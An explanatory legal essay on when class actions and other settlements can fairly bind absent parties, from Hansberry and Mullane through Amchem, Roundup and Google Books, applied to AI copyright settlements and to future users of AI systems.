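# When Agreements over AI Can Fairly Bind People Who Were Not at the Table

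## The legal tests for binding someone who was absent

A few parties often settle questions about AI that affect many other people. The law blog Transformative Private Law discusses two examples. The AI company Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion over books it had allegedly downloaded from piracy websites to train its models. Clearview AI, which collected billions of face images from the web without consent, offered the people pictured a stake in the company. Most of the books' authors and nearly all of the people pictured had no part in the talks. They were absent parties, meaning people whose rights or interests an agreement affects but who did not negotiate or sign it. Companies and governments also make deals out of court about how fast to develop AI or what limits to accept, and those deals have absent parties too.

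American judges have considered for more than eighty years when a few people may settle something for many, mostly in class actions, which are lawsuits that a few people bring for a whole group and whose outcome binds the group. The leading cases concern house sales, trust funds, gas royalties and an antique airplane, but they are a good place to start because the judges had to say exactly what an absent person is owed.

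### Bound in law and bound in practice

A contract ordinarily binds only the people who agree to it. If Ann and Ben sign a contract to sell Carla's car, Carla still owns the car and owes nothing. Judgments work the same way. In 1940, the U.S. Supreme Court called it a principle of general application that a personal judgment does not bind someone who was not made a party to the lawsuit.

That protects people less than one might hope. Suppose three AI companies promise a government that they will hold back a powerful medical model for a year. A hospital that was counting on the model has signed nothing and can still sue anyone it could sue before, but it doesn't have the model. The hospital is bound in practice, meaning that it keeps its legal claims but has to live with the agreement's effects. An author whose claim against a company disappears in a settlement is bound in law, meaning that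 they have lost a legal claim or taken on a duty because of the agreement.

American law mostly protects people from being legally bound. *What the Shutts Opt-Out Right is and What it Ought to Be* (Wolfman and Morrison, 2006) explains that courts treat a legal claim as a kind of property. The Constitution forbids taking property without due process, which is roughly a fair procedure. The hospital never owned a claim to the model, so nobody owes it notice or a hearing. This leaves a big gap for AI, because an agreement to slow down or to change a company's structure may take no claim away from anyone. The class action tests can serve as standards of fairness for such agreements, but no judge is obliged to enforce them there.

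### How a class action binds the class

Rule 23 sets out the federal procedure, and Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* gives its full text. When someone first sues on behalf of others, that person does not yet represent them. In an opinion excerpted in Open Casebook's *Jurisdiction and the Class Action Fairness Act*, the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff named Knowles could not bind the members of his proposed class by promising to limit the damages they would seek, because he did not yet represent them.

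He would have needed certification, a judge's order recognising the class. The judge must find that the group is too large for everyone to join the suit, that its members share questions of law or fact, and that the claims of the class representatives (the named plaintiffs who stand in for the rest) are typical. The representatives must also be able to protect everyone's interests "fairly and adequately". Most of the law about absent parties comes from this requirement, called adequate representation. For the usual class action over money, the judge must also find that the shared questions outweigh the individual ones and that a class action is the better way to resolve the dispute. The judge also appoints class counsel, who owe their duty to the class. In choosing them, the judge considers their experience, their knowledge of the law, the work they have done on the case and the resources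 they will commit.

Many cases reach certification only because the two sides have already agreed to settle. Rule 23 allows a judge to certify a class solely for settlement, and Wolfman and Morrison describe defendants who sought out plaintiffs' lawyers to settle with when no class action was pending. Such a defendant has some say in who its opponent will be, which is a reason to examine the resulting settlement closely.

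The next step is preliminary approval. The parties show the judge the proposed settlement, and the judge decides whether final approval is likely enough to justify notifying the class. If so, class members must be sent notice. In a money case, this must be the best notice practicable, including individual notice, by post, electronically or otherwise, to every member who can be identified with reasonable effort. It must explain in plain language what the case is about, how to leave the class, and what happens to those who stay.

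A member who gets the notice can opt out of the class and keep the right to sue alone. A member can also stay in and object, asking the judge to reject or change the settlement. Objectors must give specific grounds, and nobody may pay them to drop an objection unless the judge approves the payment. Anyone who does nothing stays in the class. Before 1966, the absent members of many class suits could wait for the result, join if the plaintiffs won, and sue separately if the plaintiffs lost. Amendments to the rule that year ended this practice. Even now, the right to leave is guaranteed only in the money cases. In classes that seek an injunction, or in which separate suits would interfere with one another, the judge may order notice but need not let anyone out.

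The judge then holds a fairness hearing and may approve the settlement only after finding it "fair, reasonable, and adequate". The judge considers whether the representatives and lawyers did their job, whether they negotiated at arm's length, whether the relief is adequate given the cost and risk of a trial, what the lawyers will be paid and when, and whether the deal treats class members equitably. If the judge approves the settlement, the release takes effect. This clause gives up the class members' legal claims against the defendant, including the claims of members who never read the notice they were sent.

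A settlement that the plaintiffs make only for themselves before class certification binds nobody else, and the current rule does not require a judge to approve it. The Advisory Committee on Civil Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2026) lists a change on this point among several ideas still under study and notes concerns about how large a revision of Rule 23 might become. Law360's *Judiciary Panel Backs Legal Finance Project, Subpoena Rules* says more bluntly that the panel declined to pursue an overhaul.

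### Four cases

Much of Rule 23 puts the Supreme Court's due process rulings into practice. The case usually taught first is *Hansberry v. Lee* (1940). Carl Hansberry bought a home in the Woodlawn area of Chicago in 1937 (Friedman 2023). White landowners in the area had signed an agreement barring Black people from buying, renting or occupying property there. The agreement took effect only if the owners of 95 percent of the street frontage signed. Neighbours sued to remove the Hansberrys, and the trial court found that the owners of only about 54 percent had signed.

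The neighbours won in the Illinois courts anyway. In an earlier lawsuit between other people, the two sides had told the judge that the 95 percent figure had been reached, a statement the later court found to be false and fraudulent. The Illinois Supreme Court treated that lawsuit as a class suit for all the landowners and held the Hansberrys, who now owned land in the area, to its result. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Some owners wanted to enforce the agreement and others wanted to be free of it, so the people who had sued to enforce it could not represent anyone resisting it, and nobody in the first case had claimed to defend the other owners. The Court did not rule on whether racial covenants were lawful. Its ruling on class suits therefore did little for a much larger group, the Black families who had never been asked to sign the agreement but were bound by it in practice because they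 could not live in Woodlawn.

*Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950), which FindLaw reprints, is about notice. A New York bank had pooled 113 small trusts, worth nearly $3 million in total, into a single fund. State law let the bank ask a court to approve its accounts, and approval would end every claim the beneficiaries had for mismanagement during the period the accounts covered. The bank notified them as the statute required, by publishing a notice in a local newspaper once a week for four weeks. The notice listed the trusts but not the beneficiaries. The court appointed Kenneth Mullane as guardian for everyone who had, or might later have, an interest in the fund's income, and he objected that the notice was inadequate.

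The Supreme Court agreed with him about beneficiaries whose addresses the bank knew. "Process which is a mere gesture is not due process," Justice Jackson wrote, and the bank had to use a method that someone who really wanted to inform these people might choose. Since it already mailed them their income, it could mail them notice too. The Court accepted that some letters would go astray, because all the beneficiaries had the same interest in an honestly run fund and a successful objection by one would help them all. Newspaper notice was enough for people the bank could not find with due diligence, even though it would probably never reach them. The bank also did not have to search for people whose interests were only future or conjectural, because the Court thought the expense might defeat the purpose of pooling small trusts.

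Thirty-five years later, in *Phillips Petroleum Company v. Shutts* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court combined notice, representation and the right to leave. Phillips had withheld royalties from the owners of gas rights while regulators considered its price increases, and later paid them without interest. Three owners sued in Kansas on behalf of a class of 33,000, whose claims averaged $100. Every member was sent a letter by first-class mail. About 3,400 people returned a form to leave the class. Letters to another 1,500 could not be delivered, and the Kansas court excluded those people, so they kept their claims. Of the 28,100 who remained, fewer than 1,000 lived in Kansas.

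The Court rejected Phillips's argument that Kansas had no power over the out-of-state owners unless they actively joined the suit. It held that silence is enough to bind an absent plaintiff, but only if the plaintiff gets the best practicable notice, a chance to take part, a chance to leave by returning a form, and adequate representation throughout. The Court limited this holding to known plaintiffs with claims wholly or mostly for money, and expressed no view about other class actions.

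*Taylor v. Sturgell* (2008), reprinted in Open Casebook's *Non-Party Preclusion*, rejected "virtual representation" as a basis for binding someone who was absent from a lawsuit. Greg Herrick, who owned a vintage F-45 airplane, sued the Federal Aviation Administration for technical documents about it and lost. Less than a month later, his friend Brent Taylor requested the same documents, and then sued with the same lawyer. The lower courts had dismissed Taylor's case because Herrick had wanted the same documents and had every reason to fight for them, so he had in effect already represented Taylor.

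The Supreme Court refused to accept any such general doctrine. It listed six situations in which a judgment can bind an outsider:

- the outsider agreed to be bound;
- the outsider has a legal relationship to a party, for example as the next owner of a property;
- a party adequately represented the outsider, as in a proper class action or a suit by a trustee or guardian;
- the outsider controlled the first lawsuit;
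- the outsider is now suing as a stand-in for someone who lost it;
- a special statute, such as the one for bankruptcy, cuts off later suits and is itself consistent with due process.

Representation is adequate only if the representative's interests align with the absent person's, and either the representative understood that she was acting for others or the court took care to protect them. Sometimes notice is also necessary. Herrick and Taylor wanted the same documents, but Herrick did not adequately represent Taylor because he had sued only for himself. The Court feared that without such limits, judges could "create de facto class actions at will". The government had also asked for a looser rule in cases about public rights. The Court declined to limit repeated suits of that kind on its own, but said that legislatures may do so, for instance by providing for a single action on behalf of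 the public at large.

### Why binding the absent might be fair

The four cases set out what judges should check, but they are less clear about why a person who unknowingly goes through these procedures has been treated fairly. People have offered roughly four answers, which lead to different conclusions in hard cases.

The simplest test is tacit consent, meaning that people who could have left but stayed have agreed to the result. *Do Mandatory Monetary Settlement Classes Violate Due Process?* reads *Shutts* as treating those who stayed as having effectively consented to the Kansas court's authority. But silence is poor evidence of agreement when the claim is worth $100 and the notice letter looks like advertising. The Court also limited the idea in the same decision, holding that Kansas could not apply its own law to everybody's claims and rejecting the argument that people who stayed in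 had consented to Kansas law. Wolfman and Morrison prefer to base the right to opt out on the owner's control of her property. Williams (2016) argues similarly that a class action transfers people's claims without their explicit consent, possibly for purposes they dislike, and that opting out protects those who object.

A second answer is that absent people can be bound if someone represented them loyally. A child does not consent to what a guardian does in court, but we may still think it fair if the guardian is good. *Hansberry* and *Taylor* fit this answer. Burch's *Adequately Representing Groups* separates the question of whether someone should represent these people at all from the question of whether she does it well. In *Assembling Class Actions*, Samuel Issacharoff describes the difficulty that once there is a class, someone must be in charge of it, and then someone must keep that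 person faithful.

Scholars disagree about how to do that. Almendares (2023), in *The Undemocratic Class Action*, thinks judges should stop looking for democratic procedures and instead check that the fee arrangements and settlement structure let the lawyer do well only if the class does. Litwak (2026) wants judges to count members' participation when deciding whether representation is adequate, and to reward lawyers who work with grassroots organisations. Almendares's approach seems better for millions of people with tiny claims, who will not come to meetings. Litwak's makes more sense for a group that is already organised, such as a writers' union.

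John Coffee of Columbia Law School prefers to rely on class members' ability to leave. He uses three terms from the economist Albert Hirschman, which *The Negotiation Class* matches to the parts of a class action: exit is opting out, voice is objecting, and loyalty is staying with a representative who does the job properly. Coffee (2000), in *Class Action Accountability*, was responding to the asbestos cases *Amchem* and *Ortiz*, in which the Supreme Court had justified representation by the "cohesion" of the class. He doubted that cohesion was a sufficient justification and warned that insisting on it might split classes into small pieces. He sees a class suing for money as closer to a collection of individuals than to a single body, so he argues that the law should protect each person's autonomy and that making exit easier should work better than trying to improve voice or loyalty. Coffee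 (2008), in *Accountability and Competition in Securities Class Actions*, adds that lawyers who can lose clients have to compete for them, which makes the lawyers more faithful.

This argument is persuasive where some members have enough at stake to go elsewhere, but much weaker where claims are small. Wolfman and Morrison observe that people with small claims rarely opt out, since a small claim usually cannot support a separate lawsuit. Where claims are large enough to make leaving worthwhile, they say, settling defendants try to get a class that nobody may leave.

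Much therefore depends on the remaining answer, review by a neutral judge. The people who negotiated a settlement all want it approved and are no longer opponents by the time of the hearing, so an objector may be the only person in the room with a reason to point out what is wrong. Judges also make mistakes, and the decisions Woolley collected show that courts disagree about whether an absent member can later attack the judgment in a new case. The Hansberrys were lucky to be able to show years later that nobody had represented them.

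### People nobody can find, and people who do not exist yet

Two of the four answers, consent through silence and the right to leave, fail completely for people who have never heard of the deal or are not yet born. Their silence is no sign of consent, and they cannot use a right they do not know about. They depend entirely on loyal representation and on the judge.

In copyright law, an orphan work is a work still in copyright whose owner cannot be found by a reasonable search. The author may have died and left the rights to relatives who don't know they own them, or the publisher may have dissolved. The owner has not given up the rights, and the work is not free to use. A New York judge rejected the Google Books settlement in 2011 partly because of such works.

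*Mullane* and *Shutts* treat missing owners differently. In *Mullane* the court bound people whom nobody could find, with a guardian to speak for them. In *Shutts* the court left out the 1,500 people whose letters came back. Leaving people out is safer for their rights and is easy when they are under five percent of the class, but it will not satisfy a company that wants to use every book in a library. Binding them is easier to defend when their interests match the others', as in a fund where everyone gains from honest management, than when the owners who turned up will share whatever money the missing ones fail to collect.

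People who do not exist yet are even worse off. They may want different things from the people now at the table, who can take money today and leave the costs for later. In *Mullane*, the New York court sensibly appointed one guardian for the fund's income and a second, James Vaughan, for its principal, so that people who wanted high payments now did not have to share a representative with people who wanted the capital preserved. This remedy was only partial, because unborn people cannot dismiss their guardian and, as the Supreme Court noted, nobody expected such a guardian to communicate with the people he represented.

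### The European alternative

Under the European Union's Representative Actions Directive of 2020, an approved body, typically a consumer organisation, brings the case instead of a fellow victim. Each member state chooses whether consumers must opt in or opt out, though consumers who live in another country always have to opt in. Under an opt-in rule, a person who stays silent is not bound, but she is not paid either. Courts review settlements less closely than in the United States. According to Transformative Private Law, a court has to check that a settlement does not contradict mandatory national law or contain unenforceable terms, and each country decides whether to add a test of fairness. Austria did not add one, on the assumption that the organisation and the company would regularly reach a fair result by themselves. The Netherlands has had a procedure closer to the American model since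 2005, with objections and a fairness hearing. Many European mass disputes, including the Dieselgate cases in Germany and Austria, ended in private settlements that no court reviewed.

### Questions to put to a deal

The cases and the arguments about them come down to seven questions, which apply to a deal made in court or outside it.

- Who was absent? It matters whether they were known, unknown, or not yet born, and whether they all wanted the same thing.
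- Who spoke for them? Someone who happened to share their interest does not count under *Taylor* unless she knew she was acting for them or a court was looking after them.
- Could they be told, by a method that a person who wanted to reach them would use?
- Could they leave, and would leaving have been worth anything to them?
- What did they lose? A release of claims over past conduct costs less than a future-conduct release, which covers things the defendant has not yet done. People bound only in practice may have lost no claim and still be much worse off.
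- Who reviewed the deal, and did that person hear from anyone who opposed it?
- Can it be undone? A court judgment is hard to reopen, while the parties to a voluntary agreement can often change it, though absent people may have no more say in the change than they had in the original.

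## The asbestos settlements and people not yet ill

Asbestos diseases can take forty years to appear. A man who worked with asbestos in the late 1940s might have felt well in 1990 and died by 1996. Lawyers call such a person a future claimant, meaning someone who has been exposed to a harm but has no symptoms yet, or whom the harm will affect only later. In the 1990s asbestos companies tried to settle with future claimants before they fell ill, and the Supreme Court struck down two of these settlements.

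### The deal in Amchem

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Amchem Products, Inc. v. Windsor* (1997). Twenty former asbestos manufacturers were negotiating as a group. In 1991, a judicial panel sent all federal asbestos cases not yet on trial to one court in Pennsylvania. Lawyers for the two sides then tried to settle every case, including those not yet filed, but the talks failed. The lawyers who had led the plaintiffs' side had thousands of clients with pending suits, and the companies told them they would resist settling those suits without "some kind of protection for the future".

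The money for the lawyers' existing clients now depended on the lawyers agreeing to terms for a much larger group of people they did not represent. Once a deal on future claims looked likely, the companies settled the existing clients' cases separately, in one instance for more than $200 million. On January 15, 1993, the two sides filed a complaint, an answer, a finished settlement and a request to certify a class, and neither side intended to go to trial.

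The class included everyone in the United States who had not yet sued and had been exposed to the companies' asbestos, either at work or through the work of someone in their household. It also included their relatives. The Court thought the class might contain millions of people. Nine named plaintiffs and their families represented all of them. More than half of the nine reported an injury in the family and the rest reported only exposure, but none was assigned specifically to represent those who were not yet ill.

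Under the settlement, someone with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, would ordinarily get between $20,000 and $200,000. Objectors said the average recovery in California was about $420,000. The payments would not rise with inflation, and the companies had to pay only a limited number of claims for each disease each year. Healthy class members got nothing at the start and gave up claims that some states allowed for medical check-ups, fear of illness and increased risk of cancer. In return the companies dropped their legal defences, including time limits, so a person who later developed a listed disease could collect without winning a lawsuit.

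Class members had three months to opt out. After that, only a few people a year could turn down the scheme's offer and go to court, and they could not seek punitive damages. The companies could withdraw after ten years, but nearly all class members were bound permanently. One objector, Margaret Balonis, said that her husband Casimir had worked around asbestos in the late 1940s and learned in May 1994, after the opt-out period had ended, that he had mesothelioma. The couple sued in Maryland and faced contempt charges, because the federal judge had forbidden class members to sue anywhere else. Casimir Balonis died in October 1996.

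### Why the healthy needed their own representative

The trial judge saw no conflict within the class because everyone wanted as much money as possible and any representative might end up with claims in several disease categories. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to two. Class members had the same interest in the size of the total but not in how to divide it. People who are already ill want generous payments now. Healthy people want a fund that will still be worth something in twenty years, a right to leave the settlement once they know what disease they have, and medical criteria that change with the science. A representative who is already sick has a strong incentive to trade those protections for a higher payment today.

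Suppose a fund of $10 million has to compensate 100 people who are ill now and 100 who will fall ill in twenty years. Prices rise by 3 percent a year, and the fund's investments earn the same. If the two groups split the fund equally, the people who are ill now get $50,000 each. The other $5 million grows to about $9 million and pays each later victim about $90,000. That will buy what $50,000 buys today.

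Suppose the settlement pays everyone the same number of dollars whenever they fall ill, with no adjustment for inflation. The fund can then afford about $64,400 each, but in twenty years that will buy only what $35,600 buys today. Omitting the adjustment therefore shifts about $14,400 from each later victim to each present one. Higher payments now also shift money to present victims, but more openly. If the people who are ill now receive $80,000 each, only $2 million remains, worth $20,000 in today's money to each later victim. The later victims also bear the risk that the forecast is too low. If 200 of them fall ill instead of 100, that $2 million gives each the equivalent of $10,000.

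The Court objected that the deal gave "no structural assurance of fair and adequate representation" to groups with different interests, though it did not accuse the nine plaintiffs of betraying anyone. The usual remedy is a subclass, a group within the class that has its own representative and often its own lawyer. The Court quoted an earlier appeals court ruling that only someone who understands that she represents one subgroup alone can consent on its behalf. It also held that the class had too little in common, since its members had been exposed to different asbestos products for different lengths of time, had different smoking histories, and lived under different state laws. A shared interest in a fair settlement could not make up for these differences. The Court also worried that lawyers who could never take such a class to trial could not use the threat of trial to get a better offer.

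The Court also questioned whether adequate notice "could ever be given to legions so unselfconscious and amorphous", though it did not need to decide the point. The notice campaign had cost millions of dollars and given materials to more than six million people. But many people did not know that they had ever been near asbestos, whereas the gas owners in *Shutts* had at least known that they owned gas rights. A healthy person who did know of her exposure could hardly judge whether $200,000 was a good price for a cancer she might never get. Nobody could notify the future spouses and children of asbestos workers.

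### A fund limited only by agreement

Another manufacturer, Fibreboard, tried to settle with a mandatory class, which nobody may leave. Rule 23 allows this when many people have claims on a fund that is too small to pay them all. Suppose a ship sinks, the victims are owed $3 million, and the owner has only $1 million of insurance to pay them. If the first victims to sue collect in full, the rest get nothing, so it makes sense to bring everyone into one case and divide the money.

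Fibreboard's insurers agreed to contribute $1.53 billion. Fibreboard, which was worth $235 million, would add $10 million, according to Quimbee's case summary, *Ortiz v. Fibreboard Corp*. Justice Souter (1999) held for a majority of seven in *Ortiz v. Fibreboard Corp* that such a class needs a fund "limited by more than the agreement of the parties".

Fibreboard's limit came out of the negotiation, whereas the limit in the shipwreck exists before anybody negotiates. The company would also have kept about 96 percent of its net worth. If an agreed sum were enough, any defendant could offer some amount, call it all the money there is, and so take away everyone's right to leave. The plaintiffs' lawyers were poorly placed to challenge the figure. According to the news report *Supreme Court voids asbestos settlement* (1999), Souter pointed out that they stood to earn large fees from both this settlement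 and a separate deal covering 45,000 other cases. The law firm WilmerHale (1999) noted two further defects. The class left out as many as a third of the claimants, many of whom had the same lawyers and had settled on better terms, and claimants with conflicting interests did not have separate lawyers.

### Agent Orange: an old settlement reopened

*Amchem* and *Ortiz* stopped settlements before they took effect, but the Agent Orange case raised the question of what happens when a court approves a bad one. Agent Orange was a herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam. In 1984 its manufacturers settled with exposed veterans, including those who were still healthy, for $180 million. The settlement paid nothing for death or disability after 1994. Grimmelmann (2013), in *Future Conduct and the Limits of Class-Action Settlements*, describes how the settlement still barred the claims of veterans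 who developed cancer later in the 1990s, even though the money was gone.

Two of these veterans, Daniel Stephenson and Joe Isaacson, sued anyway. In *Stephenson v. Dow Chemical Co* (2001), the Second Circuit federal appeals court in New York held that the settlement did not bind them, because nobody had adequately represented people who would fall ill after the cut-off. The strongest argument against them was that settlements need to be final. According to FindLaw's *United States Supreme Court Hears Challenge to Twenty-Year Old Agent Orange*, courts had already rejected two challenges on the same ground, and it was unclear whether a mass settlement could ever be final if a third could succeed. In 2003 the Supreme Court split equally in Stephenson's case, which left the ruling for him in place but set no precedent for other courts. The justices sent Isaacson's case back over a separate question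 of jurisdiction.

The veterans were not bound by the settlement, but they received no money. In 2008 the Second Circuit ruled against them and fourteen other sets of plaintiffs because the companies had made the herbicide to the government's specifications. Still, the 2001 ruling gives defendants a selfish reason to want future claimants properly represented, because a release they pay for may otherwise prove unenforceable against those claimants years later.

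### The bankruptcy objection

Justice Breyer, joined by Justice Stevens, dissented from much of *Amchem*. He accepted that the conflict between present and future victims was serious, but pointed out that it exists without a class action too, because each payment to one victim leaves less for the next. A judge in a class action at least has a duty to protect later victims, which nobody has in a series of separate lawsuits. Of every dollar spent on asbestos litigation, 61 cents went on costs and 39 cents reached victims. At least seven defendants had declared bankruptcy by the end of the trial phase of a single case. The *Amchem* settlement would have paid an estimated $1.3 billion to perhaps 100,000 people in its first ten years.

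Breyer was right to worry about bankruptcy. Owens Corning, which had taken over Fibreboard, filed for bankruptcy in 2000, and several of the twenty *Amchem* companies, including Armstrong World Industries and United States Gypsum, did so soon afterwards. A later victim would have received a capped, shrinking payment under the settlement, but might now wait years for a bankruptcy trust to pay a fraction of her claim.

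But although the risk of bankruptcy is a reason to settle with future claimants, it doesn't explain why people who are already ill should negotiate for them. Since 1994, American bankruptcy law has required the judge to appoint a representative for future claimants before an asbestos trust can cut off their claims against the company. Breyer's better point was that subclasses might be appropriate but could also make a deal impossible. He quoted Judge Jack Weinstein, who had approved the Agent Orange settlement, for the view that each new subclass exposes more conflicts. That is a real drawback, but the conflicts exist whether or not anyone raises them, and when nobody does, the absent people usually lose.

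Grimmelmann lists several scholars' proposals for protecting later victims without ruling out settlements. Deborah Hensler would require equal compensation for present and future claimants. Peter Schuck wants a stronger right to leave the settlement later, once people know what their claims are worth. Richard Nagareda would let future claimants decide later whether to sell their claims to the scheme.

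### Football players and gardeners

The settlement between the National Football League and its retired players over brain injuries followed *Amchem* closely. The class had about 20,000 members, divided into players who already had a qualifying diagnosis and players who did not. Each subclass had its own representative and lawyer. In 2014 the judge, Anita Brody, rejected a first version because she feared that its fixed fund would run out. The league then agreed to pay every valid claim for 65 years, adjusted for inflation, and a federal appeals court upheld the deal in 2016. Removing the cap probably did more for the undiagnosed players than the separate lawyers did, since a payment to one player no longer reduced what was left for another.

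Subclasses protect people only from conflicts that someone has anticipated. In the NFL concussion settlement, the court divided the class by diagnosis, so no lawyer in the negotiations represented Black players as a group. The scheme scored dementia tests on the assumption that Black players had started from a lower level of cognitive function, which made it harder for them to qualify. The league agreed to end this in 2021, after two Black former players sued.

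A much larger test, over the weed killer Roundup, is now under way in Missouri. People have brought about 200,000 claims that Roundup caused non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a blood cancer. Bayer, the German company that bought Roundup's maker, Monsanto, in 2018, denies that the product causes cancer. In the *Order denying motion for preliminary approval* (2021), a federal judge refused to approve an earlier class settlement, finding it "clearly unreasonable" for users who had not been diagnosed. One of the settlement's two main benefits for them was about four years of medical monitoring, although the lymphoma can take ten to fifteen years or longer to develop.

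Bayer tried again in February 2026, this time in a Missouri state court. DTN's *$7.3B Roundup Deal Clears Court Hurdle* (2026) reports that a federal court sent the case back there in June after a dispute over where it belonged. The choice of court matters because *Amchem* interpreted the federal class action rule. A state court applies its own rule, and only the constitutional minimum from cases like *Shutts* binds it directly. On November 20, the Missouri judge approved the settlement, worth up to $7.25 billion over as long as 21 years (Lieb, *Court approves $7.25 billion settlement with Bayer over claims Roundup weed killer*, 2026). As of December 1, opponents could still appeal (Martin, *Roundup Settlement Gains Court Approval*, 2026).

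The *Settlement Class Notice* sets out the terms, some of which seem written in response to *Amchem*. People diagnosed by March 4, 2026 and people not diagnosed by then form separate subclasses with different lawyers. Joseph Rice, one of the lawyers for the people already ill, was also class counsel in *Amchem*. From the fifth year, awards may rise by up to 2.5 percent a year for inflation. A separate $1 billion fund protects the class if Monsanto goes bankrupt. A person who falls ill later can reject her award and sue, though she must first ask for a review of the award and cannot seek punitive damages. Anyone still without a diagnosis at the sixteenth annual payment regains the right to sue for all damages, including punitive damages.

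However, later victims who reject their awards and sue can reduce the money left for other class members. Once more than 500 of the later victims have rejected their awards, Monsanto gets a credit against its payments for those who sue. The credit is 1.25 times the rejected award, rising to 3.75 times when a case comes within 90 days of trial. If a home gardener rejects $40,000 and gets that close to trial, the fund can lose $150,000. The NFL settlement avoided this problem because its fund was uncapped.

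Notice is the weakest part. The class covers almost anyone in the country who used Roundup before February 17, 2026, or was close by when someone else used it, and nobody has a list of those people. To opt out, they had to send a form with an ink signature and proof of identity by June 4. Drugwatch's *Roundup settlement opt out deadline is days away* (2026) quotes objectors who said that the class would bind millions of children and many people "who have not been conceived". The second group is smaller than it sounds, because someone conceived after the cut-off cannot have been exposed before it and could be bound only as a relative of someone who was. Binding children is a more serious problem, because a child who played on a treated lawn may develop lymphoma at thirty without ever having heard of the settlement. A class member who falls ill during the scheme and never files a claim generally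 loses all her rights and gets nothing. The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2026) includes a form for an annual notice, but much will depend on whether people see it.

In June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court changed what the later victims are giving up when it ruled that people cannot sue Bayer in state courts for failing to warn about cancer, which had been a central argument in the Roundup cases. Many people who stay in the settlement will probably do better than they would have done in court, but that doesn't show that they had a loyal representative. Goldfarb argues in *What Durnell Ruling Means For Mo. Roundup Settlement* that the ruling leaves open whether the class was put together merely to contain Monsanto's liability.

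### Future users of a technology

The asbestos workers had a great advantage over the future users of an AI system because they already existed and a lawyer could describe them. All twenty *Amchem* companies had stopped making asbestos products around 1975, so most of the exposure was in the past by 1993. Doctors also knew the main diseases by then, so it was possible to estimate how many people would fall ill and set money aside for them.

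Suppose instead that an AI company settles with people its medical chatbot has harmed, and also wants protection from claims by anyone who uses the chatbot over the next twenty years. Those future users have not been exposed to anything, nobody knows who they will be, and some are not yet born. The product will change, so a payment schedule based on today's injuries may not cover theirs. The company would also get a future-conduct release, which Grimmelmann considers more dangerous than a release of future claims because it weakens the company's reason to be careful. The Roundup settlement already partly raises this problem, because farmers still use the product. The objectors' lawyer, Gerson Smoger, complained in court that the settlement left Roundup on the market while its victims gave up punitive damages.

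The conflict in the $10 million example would arise with the chatbot too. Today's users would gain from larger payments now, while later users would gain from money held back, adjustments for inflation and a right to leave the settlement once they know what has happened to them, so somebody other than today's users should negotiate for the later ones. A subclass would not be enough, because under *Amchem* a class representative must belong to the class and have suffered the same injury, and the chatbot of 2040 has not injured anyone yet. A court could appoint a guardian, as the New York court did in *Mullane*, but the guardian would have to guess what the later users would want. Leaving their claims out of the release would be safer. They could then still sue over whatever the chatbot did to them, though the company would get less certainty for its money.

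## The Google Books settlement and owners who could not be found

In 2004 Google announced that it would scan the books of several large research libraries. It photographed every page and turned the photographs into text that anyone could search online. Readers could see all of a book if its copyright had expired, but only "snippets", a few lines around each search term, if it was still in copyright. Google did not ask the copyright owners first, though in 2005 it began letting them ask to have a book left out.

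The Authors Guild, which represents about 8,000 American writers, and three authors sued Google in September 2005 on behalf of a class of copyright owners. Five publishers brought a similar suit a month later. Google relied on fair use, a rule in American copyright law that permits some copying without the owner's permission. Samuelson (2010), in *Google Book Search and the Future of Books in Cyberspace*, recalls a 2006 workshop where about fifteen copyright professors generally thought this defence would probably succeed.

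Asking every owner for permission would have been very expensive. Samuelson cites an estimate that clearing the rights to a book cost about $1,000, before any fee to the owner. Google had scanned at least six million books that were in copyright but out of print, so clearing all of them would have cost roughly $6 billion. Scanning twenty million books cost about a tenth of that. Some of the six million were orphan works, whose owners Google could not have found however much it spent. Estimates of the number of orphan books ranged from well under 500,000 to two million or more.

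### From a search tool to a bookshop

After more than two years of confidential talks, the parties announced a settlement in October 2008. Hundreds of class members objected, and in November 2009 the parties replaced it with a narrower, 166-page version. Under one part of it, Google would pay at least $60 for each book it had already scanned, and at least $45 million in total, and the owners would give up their claims over that scanning.

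The other part set up a new business. Google could sell online copies of individual books, sell libraries and universities a subscription to the whole collection, and show readers up to 20 percent of a book for free beside advertisements. It would keep 37 percent of the revenue and pass on 63 percent. Google needed the owner's permission before showing or selling a book still in print, but it could show and sell an out-of-print book unless the owner objected.

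Google could also use the text of books, including those in print, without showing it to anyone, though neither lawsuit had mentioned such uses. Samuelson thought these uses were probably a strong reason for the project, because the text would help Google improve its search engine and automatic translation.

A new body called the Book Rights Registry would collect the owners' 63 percent, pay those who registered, and make reasonable efforts to find the others. In the first version of the deal, some of the money unclaimed by missing owners would have gone to registered owners. As Grimmelmann points out, this gave registered owners a reason to discourage the Registry from searching hard. The Justice Department criticised the arrangement, and the second version dropped it. Instead, the Registry could spend some of the unclaimed money on the search after five years and give the rest to literacy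 charities after ten. Giving unclaimed settlement money to a related cause is known as cy pres.

The second version also created an "unclaimed works fiduciary", an independent person inside the Registry who would make certain decisions, such as some about pricing, for owners who had not come forward. This protection was weak. Grimmelmann notes that, despite the title, the agreement did not require the fiduciary to have any enforceable duty of loyalty to the missing owners. The fiduciary would also have started work only after the court approved the settlement, too late to bargain over its terms or object to them. In *Mullane*, by contrast, the guardian could attack the bank's accounts before the court approved them. Several outside groups asked the court to appoint a separate lawyer for the missing owners.

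### How silence became permission

Chin (2011), in *The Authors Guild et al v. Google Inc*, quotes a letter from a Texas author about her grandfather, who self-published a memoir called *Dust and Snow* in 1988 and died in the 1990s. His three daughters inherited the copyright. The family knows who owns the book, but Google would probably have failed to find them because the grandfather was both author and publisher, and he had died.

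Suppose the daughters had never heard of the case, and that the memoir met the settlement's registration rule. They owned an American copyright in January 2009, so they were in the class, and they stayed in it because they did not opt out by the deadline a year later. The memoir was out of print, so Google could sell it by default. Selling a whole book without permission is ordinarily clear infringement, but the daughters could not sue because the release covered "any act or omission authorized by" the agreement, including acts after it took effect. If Google sold a copy for $7.99, about $5 would go to the Registry. If nobody claimed the money within ten years, it could go to charity. Google could keep selling the memoir until its copyright ran out in the 2060s without anyone ever needing an answer from the daughters.

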